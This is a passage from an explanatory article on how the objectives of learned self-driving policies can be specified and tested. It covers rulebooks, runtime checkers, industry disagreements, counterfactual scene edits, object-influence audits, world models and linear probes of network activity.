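The order also forces developers to state some uncomfortable choices. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that wouldn't, so the car hits the obstacle.

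*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a written ranking of driving rules matches people's judgement. Its 19 rules range from collisions with pedestrians to passenger comfort. Because the rules have more than $10^{35}$ possible orders, the team sorted them into groups and ranked the groups. They then compared this ranking with an existing set of human preferences between pairs of paths in 92 scenes, leaving out progress and comfort because the data didn't cover them. The ranking agreed with people's overall preference about 81% of the time, compared with about 84% for the typical individual in the data set. The rulebook therefore did nearly as well as a person, though only at comparing paths that somebody else had supplied.

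Small changes in wording affected the results. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's ranking changed in 69 comparisons, and a different rule decided the result in 171. A more fundamental disagreement with people arose when pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving to restore the clearance higher, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Choosing a separate rule order for each scene raised agreement to about 86%, which suggests that no single order fits every situation.

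### What a specification leaves open

The nuTonomy planner used its rulebook to choose a path, so the rules were the car's objective, much as a cost function would be. For a cloned policy, the same rulebook is only an external standard. The policy may satisfy it because it learned to keep clear of obstacles, because it copied drivers who did, or because it relied on a misleading cue that the test never separated from the right one.

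A policy that satisfies every rule may still have a good deal of freedom in how it drives. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively combined with a permission to drive assertively. A car that waits indefinitely behind a parked van satisfies the following-distance rule, and so does one that passes at the first safe opportunity. Something other than the rule has to determine which of these the car does.

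Adding rules can reduce this freedom. Chang and colleagues include a progress rule, which requires the car to eventually reach its destination, and a rulebook with a complete ranking puts nearly every pair of outcomes in order. But perfect compliance then becomes rare. In simulated traffic with pedestrians, a conventional rule-based planner broke at least one of the 19 rules in 86% of the drives their searches generated, and a network trained by reinforcement learning did so in 98%. The searches were designed to find failures, so these figures don't describe ordinary driving, but they show why a tester needs to know which rule a car broke and how badly, as well as whether it broke any.

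Rules also depend on a representation of the things they mention, such as lanes and vehicles. RSS measures distances along and across the lane, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have to convert positions on a curving road into lane coordinates before applying any formula. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) points out that errors in a basic condition such as "in the same lane" carry through to the margin of every rule that uses it. A simulator already records where the lanes and cars are, but on a real road something has to detect them. A network that outputs only steering and braking gives a checker no list of lanes or vehicles to use, even if its internal activity contains the information. In Bagnell's example from Aurora, engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" only if the system has "a meaningful notion of 'roadway'".

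Many end-to-end systems do output a description of the scene. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that training the parts of a system together doesn't mean removing the structure between them. UniAD, a widely studied research model, outputs detected objects, forecasts of their movement and a map of the road as well as a plan. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced only UniAD's learned planner, trying 16 conventional planners in turn. Nine of them drove better in simulation than the original. In one scene, the learned planner hit a car after four seconds and scored 1 out of 100. The best conventional planner used the same network's detection of that car, passed it and scored 99.

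The network had therefore provided the facts that a written rule needed, but its own planner didn't act on them adequately. Seven of the conventional planners did no better than the learned one, so written rules don't guarantee good driving either.

### Checking the path before the car takes it

If the system exposes lanes and objects, engineers can apply rules while the car is driving, not only in tests. Aurora does this when its system chooses a path. Several times a second, one component proposes many paths and another ranks them. Bagnell explains that the first component proposes only paths the truck can physically drive. The ranking then applies what Aurora calls invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) gives stopping at red lights as an example. Some invariants cover events that expert drivers have rarely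 met, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway, so there are few recordings to copy.

Within those limits, a function learned from expert driving ranks the options. Urmson says that rules alone can't settle when to change lanes into a small gap. The answer may depend on whether another driver has slowed down to make room and how close the truck is to its exit.

Waymo has an onboard layer that runs after the learned model and can reject a path. In its August 2026 list of lessons, Waymo explains that this layer tests each path against physical limits, collision risk and traffic law. The layer is itself an AI system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so the laws may be written down, but the layer's judgement of whether a path breaks them comes partly from training.

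Waymo calls the layer independent, and how independent it is matters. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a Mobileye investor presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes a design for judging where the lane is. It combines a primary system, a guardian that checks whether the primary's answer is valid, and a fallback that takes over if it isn't. If each fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the combination fails only when at least two of them fail together. There are three pairs, so the probability is at most about $3\varepsilon^2$. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million.

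This gain disappears if the systems fail for the same reason. A guardian that gets its information about the road from the same network as the policy will approve a path through a van that the network has missed. In its December 2025 account, Waymo describes one decoder that generates both the car's path and signals for validating it. A mistake in that decoder could affect both, and the validation layer would need other information to catch it.

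Waymo's Critic evaluates recorded and simulated drives rather than the next few seconds of a live one. It identifies faults ranging from illegal driving to uncomfortable braking. Waymo also uses these judgements as rewards and penalties when it trains the driving model in simulation, so standards that began outside the policy help shape it.

NVIDIA's arbitration layer also works while the car is driving, selecting either a conventional planner's path or a learned planner's. According to the summit report from 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, the learned planner comes from Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 34 billion parameters that NVIDIA compresses to about 2 billion for use in a car.

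### Does the combined system have a written objective?

A small example shows what a check adds. Suppose that, behind the parked van, a learned policy waits with probability 0.6, passes with a metre to spare with probability 0.3, and passes with 20 centimetres to spare with probability 0.1. A checker rejects the last option. If the system then picks again among the remaining paths, it waits 67% of the time and passes 33% of the time. For any allowed action $a$, the new probability $\pi'(a)$ satisfies

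$$\log \pi'(a) = \log \pi(a) + c(a) + \text{constant}$$

where $c(a)$ is 0 if the checker allows the action and minus infinity if it doesn't. In the simplest implied reward, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. The combined system's reward therefore has two parts, a written one that rules out certain paths and a learned one that decides everything else. Anyone can read the first in the specification. The second is as ambiguous as it was before.

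The outcome also depends on what the car does when the checker rejects a path. If it always waits after a rejection, it waits 70% of the time overall and passes 30%. Engineers who choose that fallback have built a small preference for waiting into the system, even if they think of it only as a safety measure.

A car with a checker has written limits, and how much of its driving they explain depends on how often they change what the car does. If the checker rejects one path in a million, the written rules have very little effect on everyday driving, though they may matter enormously when they apply.

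Aurora's ranker comes closer to a full objective. It chooses by scoring candidate paths, so it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, and engineers can calculate the score for any path. But most of the scoring is learned from data rather than written by engineers. Knowing where an objective is stored makes it much easier to test, but doesn't by itself explain what it favours.

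When a system has two competing planners, whether its goal can be written from outside depends on how the arbitration layer compares their paths. A layer that uses a written score, like the weighted average in Mosaic, gives the combined system a written objective, but only for choosing between the two paths.

### What the companies disagree about

Mobileye has argued most openly that outsiders should be able to change the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?*, ask how fast a car should drive down a residential street lined with parked vehicles. Driving slowly protects a child who might run out, but driving too slowly holds everyone up. They want companies to make such trade-offs transparent so that society can influence them through regulation, and they doubt that a pure end-to-end system can give regulators that control.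 Mobileye suggests that one country might require longer following distances while another puts more weight on fitting into traffic.

Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argues that people's values are easier to learn from their driving than to write down. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as saying that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", such as a puddle that fills the car's lane. He says that training on human data teaches the cars values in line with people's own.

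Chang and colleagues discuss a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and describe this as ranking passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. As a permanent ranking, that would also let the car cross the centre line to avoid a slight bump. To rule that out, developers would have to state how deep the puddle must be and how far ahead the road must be clear, then write similar conditions for branches, potholes and broken glass. Chang and colleagues allow the ranking to change with the situation, but someone still has to specify the situations.

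However, people do not always act on their values. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) point out that imitation favours common but wrong behaviour over rare but correct behaviour. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so an accurate copy would do the same. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite Elon Musk's account of how Tesla had to remove these rolling stops from its training data. They conclude that the hand-written rules have moved from the car's software to the preparation of the data, where mistakes may be harder to find. Their company, Mobileye, competes with Tesla, but the example is strong because whoever removed the rolling stops was applying a rule that the recorded drivers didn't follow.

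Wayve objects to written rules on safety grounds. Wayve's vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, says in a Reuters story that TimesLIVE carried in July 2026 that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in hard-to-predict situations, whereas people stay safe by becoming more cautious. Wayve still uses some safety checks, since its system maps how traffic may develop and identifies safe paths through it. Waymo told Reuters that end-to-end models can't guarantee safety at scale, and it calls its validation layer "non-negotiable".

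These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cloned policies learn rare situations slowly, so engineers have reason to write rules for the ones they can foresee, such as wrong-way traffic. Badrinarayanan is talking about situations that nobody foresaw. A written rule may be wrong there, but a cloned policy also has no recorded human response to copy, and developers would have to show in tests that it is cautious in unfamiliar scenes rather than assume so.

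Every company in the dispute favours the approach that suits its business. Mobileye sells driving systems to carmakers and developed RSS, which it says already forms the basis of a Chinese industry standard. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour its long head start in testing and driving data. Tesla's fleet can supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, which is most useful if data can replace rules. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion and wants to license its software to any carmaker in any country, which is easier if nobody has to write rules for each place. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, calls its combination of rules and learning the only safe and viable approach. NVIDIA sells the computers that run the software, and a design with both kinds of planner lets it supply customers on either side.

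Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end models should be quicker to deploy, but that he wouldn't call either technology safer. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system and considers it the most advanced available, but Nissan's technology chief says it is difficult to see how the system makes decisions.

For some parts of driving, the companies could agree on rules the driving must satisfy without agreeing on how to train a policy. A regulator who thinks cars should allow for harder braking by the vehicle ahead can change one number in RSS, which raises the required gap in the earlier example from 56.5 to 61.5 metres, and require a checker to enforce it on any car that can measure the gap. Nobody has a comparable formula for how long to wait behind a van before pulling out, and even Aurora, with its invariants, learns such judgements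 from expert drivers.

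## What does changing one thing in a scene reveal?

A car that keeps well clear of a pedestrian obeys a rule about clearance even if the pedestrian had no influence on its path. It may have been moving slowly for some other reason. An engineer can check whether the pedestrian mattered with a counterfactual test, by removing the pedestrian from the camera image, running the same policy again and comparing the two plans. Only the pedestrian's presence has changed, so any difference between the plans must come from that, apart from randomness in the policy.

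If a policy drives the way it does to avoid hitting people, removing someone from the car's path should change the plan, usually by letting the car go further. Removing someone from a distant pavement shouldn't change the plan, and neither should new lighting that leaves everyone visible. A tester needs both kinds of edit, because a policy whose plans shift whenever the image changes would also respond to a missing pedestrian, and a policy that ignored its cameras wouldn't respond to new lighting.

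In recorded driving, the possible cues usually appear together. An edited scene takes away one of them and keeps the others.

### Deleting the road users who didn't matter

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, ran a forerunner of these tests on recordings from Waymo's cars. Five people labelled each 20-second scene, marking every road user who had influenced the car, and a road user counted as relevant if any of them marked it. On average, only 13% of road users were relevant. The team then deleted all the others and gave the edited scenes to networks that predict the path the Waymo car took. These networks don't control a car, but their task of reproducing a recorded path is also the task in imitation learning.

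Each network proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Deleting road users who hadn't affected the driving should have left the error unchanged, but it changed by 25–38%, depending on the network. Comparing only the average errors before and after the deletions would have hidden most of this change. One network's average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres because the deletions improved some predictions and worsened others, but its error in individual scenes rose or fell by an average of 0.14 metres.

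Some of the change may come from unfamiliarity, since a street without most of its traffic looks unlike the training data. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across the networks fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the relevant ones produced an average change of 0.145 metres. The networks therefore responded more to the road users that people considered important. After some deletions, however, the predicted paths did not follow the layout of the road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the networks had been inferring the road's layout from other vehicles, even though they also received a map.

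They also point out a problem with removing road users one at a time. If two pedestrians block the same path, removing either one leaves the plan unchanged, even though both matter. An unchanged plan is therefore good evidence that the removed pedestrian had no influence only if nothing else in the scene gave the car the same reason to stop.

### Taking a pedestrian out of the picture

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used edited camera images to test six complete driving policies with publicly released weights. The policies learned largely from recorded driving, but some had further training. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, for example, also received reinforcement learning, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026).

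Yang and colleagues made two edited versions of each image. In one, they removed a pedestrian near the car's path and painted in the background. In the other, they kept the pedestrian but made the image look like a night scene by darkening it, reducing its colour and adding a blue tint and noise. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, 89.9% of the darkened ones and 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed. Repainting can also leave traces that affect a policy, so the team tested the effect of repainting patches of empty road. It was 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

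Each policy then planned the next 2.5 seconds for all three images. Let $X^O_t$ be the car's planned position at time $t$ for the original image, $X^R_t$ its position with the pedestrian removed, and $X^N_t$ its position with the night-style lighting. Yang and colleagues compared the plans at 26 moments, a tenth of a second apart:

$$F = \frac{1}{26}\sum_t \lVert X^O_t - X^R_t \rVert \qquad\qquad I = \frac{1}{26}\sum_t \lVert X^O_t - X^N_t \rVert$$

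$F$ is the average distance the pedestrian moves the plan, and $I$ is the average distance the lighting moves it. If a policy responds to people but not to lighting, $F$ should be much larger than $I$ when someone is in the way.

A large $F$ alone does not show avoidance, because a policy could respond to a pedestrian by speeding up. Yang and colleagues therefore count a response as avoidance only if the plan moves by at least 0.5 metres, the average clearance from the pedestrian grows by at least 0.5 metres, and $F$ exceeds $I$.

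Suppose a car is travelling at 4 m/s and a pedestrian is standing 9 metres ahead. With the pedestrian removed, the policy plans to continue at the same speed through the spot where the pedestrian stood. With the pedestrian visible, it plans to brake at 1 m/s². $F$ is then 1.06 metres, and the average clearance grows by 0.92 metres. If darkening the image moves the plan steadily further ahead of the original, so that it ends a metre beyond it, $I$ is 0.5 metres and the braking counts as avoidance. Braking at just over 0.6 m/s² would also have counted, so the definition doesn't require an emergency stop.

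### Fifteen cases out of 787

The team applied this definition to 246 scenes from Singapore, giving 1,476 combinations of policy and scene. Only 35 met all three conditions. That figure is hard to interpret because in most of the scenes the recorded car was standing still and so had no need to avoid anyone.

Yang and colleagues therefore ran every scene again with the car's speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres a second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian actually walked. The policies avoided the pedestrian in 15 of these cases, or 1.9%. The rate was this low even though most of the cases faced an easier test, with only the first two conditions to meet, because the team had no night-style plans at the added speeds. For every policy, the median change in clearance was 3 centimetres or less.

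When plans did move, they often moved the wrong way. At the recorded speeds, the plan moved in 121 cases. The clearance grew in 43 of them and shrank in 42.

The table below shows how the policies differ on a separate set of frames from Boston and Singapore. Hazard sensitivity measures how much safer a plan is when the pedestrian is visible, in cases where the plan made without the pedestrian comes too close. It runs from −1 to 1 and combines whether the plan hits the pedestrian, how close it comes, how soon it comes within a metre, and the average clearance. The last column gives the percentage of plans at 8 metres a second that would hit the pedestrian.

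| Policy | Planned distance, relative to the human driver's | Hazard sensitivity | Effect of pedestrian divided by effect of lighting | Collisions, pedestrian visible / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 7.6 / 9.2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 3.1 / 6.1 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 40.5 / 36.6 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 32.1 / 29.8 |
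| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 11.2 / 11.2 |
| Human driver | 1.00 | 0.57 | – | – |

The human figure uses the recorded human path in place of the policy's plan. It is only a rough reference, because the two may differ for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. Even so, the gap between 0.57 and 0.10 is large.

DiffusionDrive's plans are half as long as the human's, so they often end before they reach anyone. Removing the pedestrian hardly changes how many of them would end in a collision, so a low collision count doesn't show that the policy is cautious around people. If further training lengthened its plans, more of them could end in a collision. Ordinary open-loop scores don't reveal the problem either, because removing the pedestrian changed the policies' average distance from the human's path by 7 centimetres at most.

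### Does the diagnosis carry over to another city?

Yang and colleagues made seven predictions from 88 Boston frames before calculating any results for 148 frames from Singapore, where cars drive on the left rather than the right. Four of the predictions held. In Singapore too, lighting moved every policy's plans more than the pedestrian did, and SimLingo had the most collisions whether or not the pedestrian was visible. The policies also ranked in roughly the same order as in Boston by planned distance and by how steady their plans were when a pedestrian who required no reaction disappeared.

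The evidence for that last ordering is weak. The team had registered a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, and the result was exactly 0.60. The test covered only five policies because the team added Alpamayo-1.5 later. With five policies, a random ordering reaches 0.60 about one time in six.

The exact scores didn't transfer well, with only 60% falling within the range estimated in Boston. The prediction that hazard sensitivity would stay clearly below 0.15 also failed, because the uncertainty ranges for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 extended to 0.18 and 0.20. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 frames are enough to establish that lighting outweighs the pedestrian, but that measuring hazard sensitivity takes hundreds of frames in which the car needs to react.

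### How far to trust the result

All of these tests were open-loop. A policy on the road makes a new plan many times a second, so one that barely responds in a single plan might respond more strongly in the next. The plans also covered only 2.5 seconds, the longest period that all six policies share. Setting the speed input to 8 metres a second is also a problem for policies that receive several successive images, because images from a stationary car contradict that speed.

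SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, so real photographs are very different from its training data. Its poor results may reflect that mismatch more than what it learned. The overall result holds without it, because none of the other five scored above 0.10 for hazard sensitivity. The result for Alpamayo-1.5 also agrees with Cercola and colleagues' finding that the same model responded too weakly to stationary obstacles.

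Learned planners respond to some edits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to match recorded paths using a single front camera, then changed one feature of the image at a time. In one scene, changing a green traffic light to red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the plan, but in a third the planner hardly responded to a clearly visible stop sign. These are individual examples, and the team concentrated on edits that should make a car stop because the link between image and plan was strongest there. Red lights and pedestrians also differ in how often they appear in recordings and how consistently drivers stop for them.

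### Testing every object

Yang and colleagues chose which pedestrian to remove, whereas *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests every object a planner has detected. It deletes objects one by one from the planner's internal list, without changing the image, and measures how much each deletion changes the plan. It then compares this influence with an estimate of whether the object could physically affect the car.

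For each object, let $m$ be its influence, scaled so that the most influential object in the scene scores 1. Let $\rho$ be its physical relevance, which is high if the object is in or entering the car's path, or if the car would soon hit it. For a single frame, the reliance score is

$$\text{score} = m\,(1-\rho)$$

The audit flags an object as a likely shortcut if its score exceeds 0.5. The score is zero if $\rho$ is 0.6 or more, so the audit never flags a clearly relevant object. The full formula has an extra factor for objects whose influence varies with conditions such as the weather.

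To test the audit, Guo and colleagues wrote a simple artificial planner with known shortcuts. It brakes for real hazards, but also for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. The table applies the formula to the average values for four kinds of object.

| Object | Influence $m$ | Physical relevance $\rho$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
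| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The mailbox influences the planner but is physically irrelevant. Both properties are needed to distinguish it from the vehicle ahead, which is relevant, and from a tree that the planner ignores. The billboard's average influence is low because it affects the planner only in sunny scenes.

Across 400 scenes, 95% of the objects that the audit flagged were real shortcuts, and it found 89% of all the shortcuts. The F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone found slightly more of the shortcuts but also flagged many real hazards, for an F1 of 0.50. The test favoured the audit, because Guo and colleagues planted the kind of shortcut that it can detect. The planner that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested responded to traffic cones but not to the roadworks sign. Cones in the car's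 lane are physically relevant, so the audit would not flag them and would miss this shortcut. It would also miss reliance on the car's own speed or on a target point, since neither is an object in the scene.

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a published planner trained on real driving, using 81 frames from nuScenes. On average, a physically relevant object influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as an irrelevant one. They also found that the most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the plan about as much as the average relevant object. This second result is less concerning than it sounds, because each frame had about 50 objects, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of dozens of values is usually well above their average.

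The ratio of 9.5 is less reassuring than it looks next to the results for Yang and colleagues' six policies, because it covers a different planner and measures something different. Relevant objects changed SparseDrive's plan by less than 5% on average. The ratio shows that they affected the plan much more than irrelevant objects did, but not that the planner responded enough to avoid hitting them. A policy could do well on this audit and still fail to avoid pedestrians.

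### Tests that pass by construction

Guo and colleagues also tried to repair planners by making them ignore irrelevant objects. They found that the obvious test, deleting every object with low physical relevance and checking whether the plan stays the same, can't show whether the repair worked. If the repair has already removed those objects from the planner's input, deleting them again changes nothing. A crude repair that removed every object with low relevance scored a perfect 1.00 on all four versions of the artificial planner. It suppressed 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on.

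They solved this by choosing the test objects without using the relevance score. In one version, they inserted a new irrelevant object at the roadside and measured whether the plan changed. The score for their own, more selective repair then fell from 0.983 to 0.969. The difference was small for this planner but larger for one that relied more on shortcuts.

The same problem can arise without any repair. Yang and colleagues' steadiness measure gives a perfect score to a policy that never responds to pedestrians, and they warn readers to interpret it alongside hazard sensitivity. A developer who published only the steadiness score could make such a policy look good.

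### Changing how someone behaves

In a closed-loop test, a tester changes how one road user behaves and lets the simulation continue, so that the car and other road users can react. Removing a pedestrian from a single image doesn't show what happens after the change.

*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe recorded scene and looks for the road user whose behaviour keeps it safe. The danger score for two vehicles approaching a crossing is their relative speed divided by the sum of half a second and the gap between their arrival times. At a relative speed of 10 metres a second, vehicles score 4 if they arrive two seconds apart and 10 if they arrive half a second apart. The program picks the road user with the highest danger score, giving priority to crossing conflicts. It then steers that road user towards the crossing point and closes the time gap. In one scene,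 a vehicle that had waited at a side road pulls out instead.

A traffic model learned from recordings controls how the other road users respond. In simulations of 100 scenes, averaged over horizons of eight to ten seconds, the altered road user collided with the car in 22.7% of cases. With an earlier method, CCDiff, the rate was 12.3%, and the simulated paths strayed further from the recorded ones. The researchers ran each method 16 times on every scene and kept the most dangerous result, so these percentages compare ways of creating dangerous scenes and don't measure how often any driving policy would crash.

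An engineer could put a policy in control of the car and run both versions of the scene. If the policy brakes when the other vehicle pulls out, that is better evidence than a single plan, because the braking has to work. But the cause of any difference between the runs is harder to identify, because after a few seconds the car is in a different place and the surrounding traffic has reacted. A crash also may not be the policy's fault, since the program deliberately removes the margin that had prevented one. To interpret the result, the engineer needs a rule about what the car could reasonably have done, such as RSS.

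### What would have happened in this episode?

Some simulators generate the scene itself. A driving world model is a network that takes recent camera images and a proposed path for the car, and produces video of what the camera would record along that path. The developers of several such models, including Vista, Drive-WM and Waymo's world model, have said their models can simulate counterfactual events.

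Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the usual way of running these models doesn't produce a counterfactual prediction. Suppose a recording shows another car pulling out of a side street, and an investigator wants to know what would have happened if the self-driving car had accelerated. The model normally receives the new path and only the images from before the other car moved, so nothing in its input shows that the other car pulled out.

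If $H$ is the history up to the moment of choice, $a'$ the alternative action and $C$ what the camera recorded afterwards, the two predictions are

$$p(Y \mid H, a') \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(Y_{a'} \mid H, C)$$

The left-hand expression describes the futures that could follow the alternative action in scenes with this history, while the right-hand one describes what would have followed in this episode. If cars in similar scenes pull out 30% of the time, even a perfect model given only $H$ and $a'$ will show the car pulling out in 30% of its videos. But the investigator already knows that the car did pull out, and it would have had little time to react to the changed action over the next second, so it should pull out in every video.

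To answer the investigator's question, one must first use the whole recording to infer the state of the world, including what the other driver was about to do. One then changes the car's action and predicts the result from that state.

Real driving never shows what would have happened if the car had acted differently, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action. They built 186 cases and scored each generated video from 0, if it resembled a run in which the event never happened, to 1, if it matched the correct rerun. On one of their two similarity measures, the models Vista and DrivingWorld averaged 0.38 and 0.31. The researchers then transferred what the camera had recorded to the new viewpoint and had the same models fill in the gaps. The averages rose to 0.70 and 0.67 without retraining.

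The test covered only one second after the change, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts. Over longer periods, a pedestrian might stop because the car had slowed, and copying the pedestrian's recorded movements would then be wrong. Both models also ran on simulated images unlike their training data, which may have lowered their scores. That wouldn't affect the underlying argument, since a model can't reproduce an event it has no information about.

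A general future is often good enough for testing a policy, which only requires a plausible scene, but not for comparing a recorded drive with a generated one. If the other car appears only in the recording, the two drives differ in more than the car's action, so the tester can't attribute the difference in outcome to that action. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem when comparing plans by running each policy on both images, but their clearance figures still assume that the pedestrian would have walked the same way whatever the car did.

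### Who decides what should matter?

Each of these tests depends on somebody's judgement of what a car should respond to. Roelofs and colleagues call causality "an inherently subjective label", and their labellers often disagreed. Of the road users counted as relevant, 24% had been marked by only one labeller in five. The instructions also settled some difficult cases in advance. In a queue of traffic, for example, labellers were to mark only the car directly in front, even though braking at the head of the queue would eventually make that car brake too. Guo and colleagues replace the labellers with a formula, but they still had to choose how wide a path to check and how much extra weight to give pedestrians.

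A counterfactual test on its own shows only what the plan is sensitive to, for example that it moved 40 centimetres when the image got darker. The tester has to compare that movement with a norm to call it a fault, or to call another movement avoidance. The test can then show whether the policy meets the norm in the scenes tested, but it can't reveal the policy's goal by itself.

An engineer has to think of two possible goals before setting up a scene in which they would lead to different driving, as in the earlier example of the vans and the parked skip. Manalu and colleagues avoid choosing the object themselves by removing whichever one appears in the model's output as the reason for its action, but they still have to decide what change in the plan would be appropriate.

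Almost everyone agrees that a car should respond to a person it is about to hit, so the 15 cases out of 787 are a poor result under any theory of objectives. Yang and colleagues also treat any response to darkness as interference, which is more debatable. Three policies did plan to drive faster in the darkened images, DiffusionDrive by 37%, but DiffusionDriveV2 planned to drive 8% slower and keep further from the pedestrian. That change also counts against it in their ratio, although many driving instructors would recommend it.

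## What do probes of the network's internal activity find?

DiffusionDriveV2 produced slower driving plans when the image got darker. The network may have predicted that someone could step into the road, mapped the dark image to a slow plan without predicting anything, or given a slow plan a better score than a fast one. All three processes would produce the same plan, so researchers have to examine the network's internal activity between the image and the plan to distinguish them.

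### Predictions, plans and valuations

The table gives an example of each possibility for a car behind a parked van.

| Kind of information | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Where other road users will go | The oncoming car will reach the van in three seconds |
| Plan | Where the car itself will go | The car will pull out in four seconds |
| Valuation | Which outcome is better | Waiting four seconds is better than pulling out now |

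Only a valuation would be an objective in the strict sense, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internal score. A prediction is useful for any goal, since even a driver who wanted to hit an oncoming car would need to know when it will arrive. A plan determines what the car does next, but a network can produce one as a fixed response to the scene. A valuation must also cover the options the car doesn't take, and it must influence the choice.

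Researchers usually look for such information with linear probes. As a network processes a scene, each layer produces a list of numbers, $g$. Researchers record $g$ for many scenes, label each scene with the fact they are interested in, and train a probe that gives every possible answer $k$ a score:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe picks the answer with the highest score, and the weights $w_k$ are almost all it learns. Because the probe can only multiply and add, its success on new scenes shows that the network's activity contains the answer in an easily accessible form.

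A successful probe doesn't prove that the network computed the answer. If the network's input already lists a car's position and speed, a probe on the raw input could estimate where that car will be one second later. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the raw input and compare the two. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the information. Alpamayo-1.5, for example, often planned paths into obstacles that Cercola and colleagues' probe could detect in its activity. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activity and see what happens to the output.

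### What a cloned driver represents about other cars

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed three models: two small driving policies of similar size, one trained by behaviour cloning and the other by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a published model that learns from recordings to predict the paths of several vehicles at once. The two policies learned from scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, excluding any with traffic lights. They receive the coordinates of their destination. They also receive lists of vehicles and road points instead of camera images, so the study doesn't cover how a network detects things.

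The team divided the area around the car into an 8×8 grid of cells, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained linear probes to predict which cell a vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. The table shows the gain in the probes' average F1 score across cells from using the network's activity instead of the raw input. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false answers.

| Policy | Other vehicles, 1 s ahead | Other vehicles, 4 s ahead | The car itself, 1 s ahead | The car itself, 4 s ahead |
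|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned, 80,000 scenes | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Reinforcement-learned, 10,000 scenes | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.29 | +0.28 |

Both policies represent much more about their own car's future than about other vehicles' futures. Probes of the cloned policy had a full F1 score above 0.5 for the car itself but below 0.1 for other vehicles. Probes of SMART, which has to predict other vehicles' paths, continued to outperform probes of the raw input at longer range.

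The result for the car's own path is evidence of something like a plan, because the cloned policy outputs only its next movement and doesn't have to represent where it will be in four seconds. But "plan" may be too strong. If a car always drives towards a known destination in the same way, its future path is predictable, and a probe could pick up whatever makes it predictable.

With more training data, the cloned policy's activity came to favour vehicles that would be close to the car a second later over distant ones. Among the nearby vehicles, however, it didn't clearly separate those approaching from those moving away.

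### One second before a crash

Jeon and colleagues also examined simulated drives that ended in a collision. For each part of the grid, they compared the probe's signal in the last few seconds with its average over all drives. In the cloned policy, the signal was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before impact, and became clearly concentrated around the car only in the last second (ten steps). The reinforcement-learned policy showed a similar pattern, although it crashed so rarely that there were few cases to analyse.

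The team considers one second before a crash too late to avoid it, but that depends on speed. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, so it would hit a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead. At 10 metres a second, the car would be 10 metres away and could stop in just over 6.

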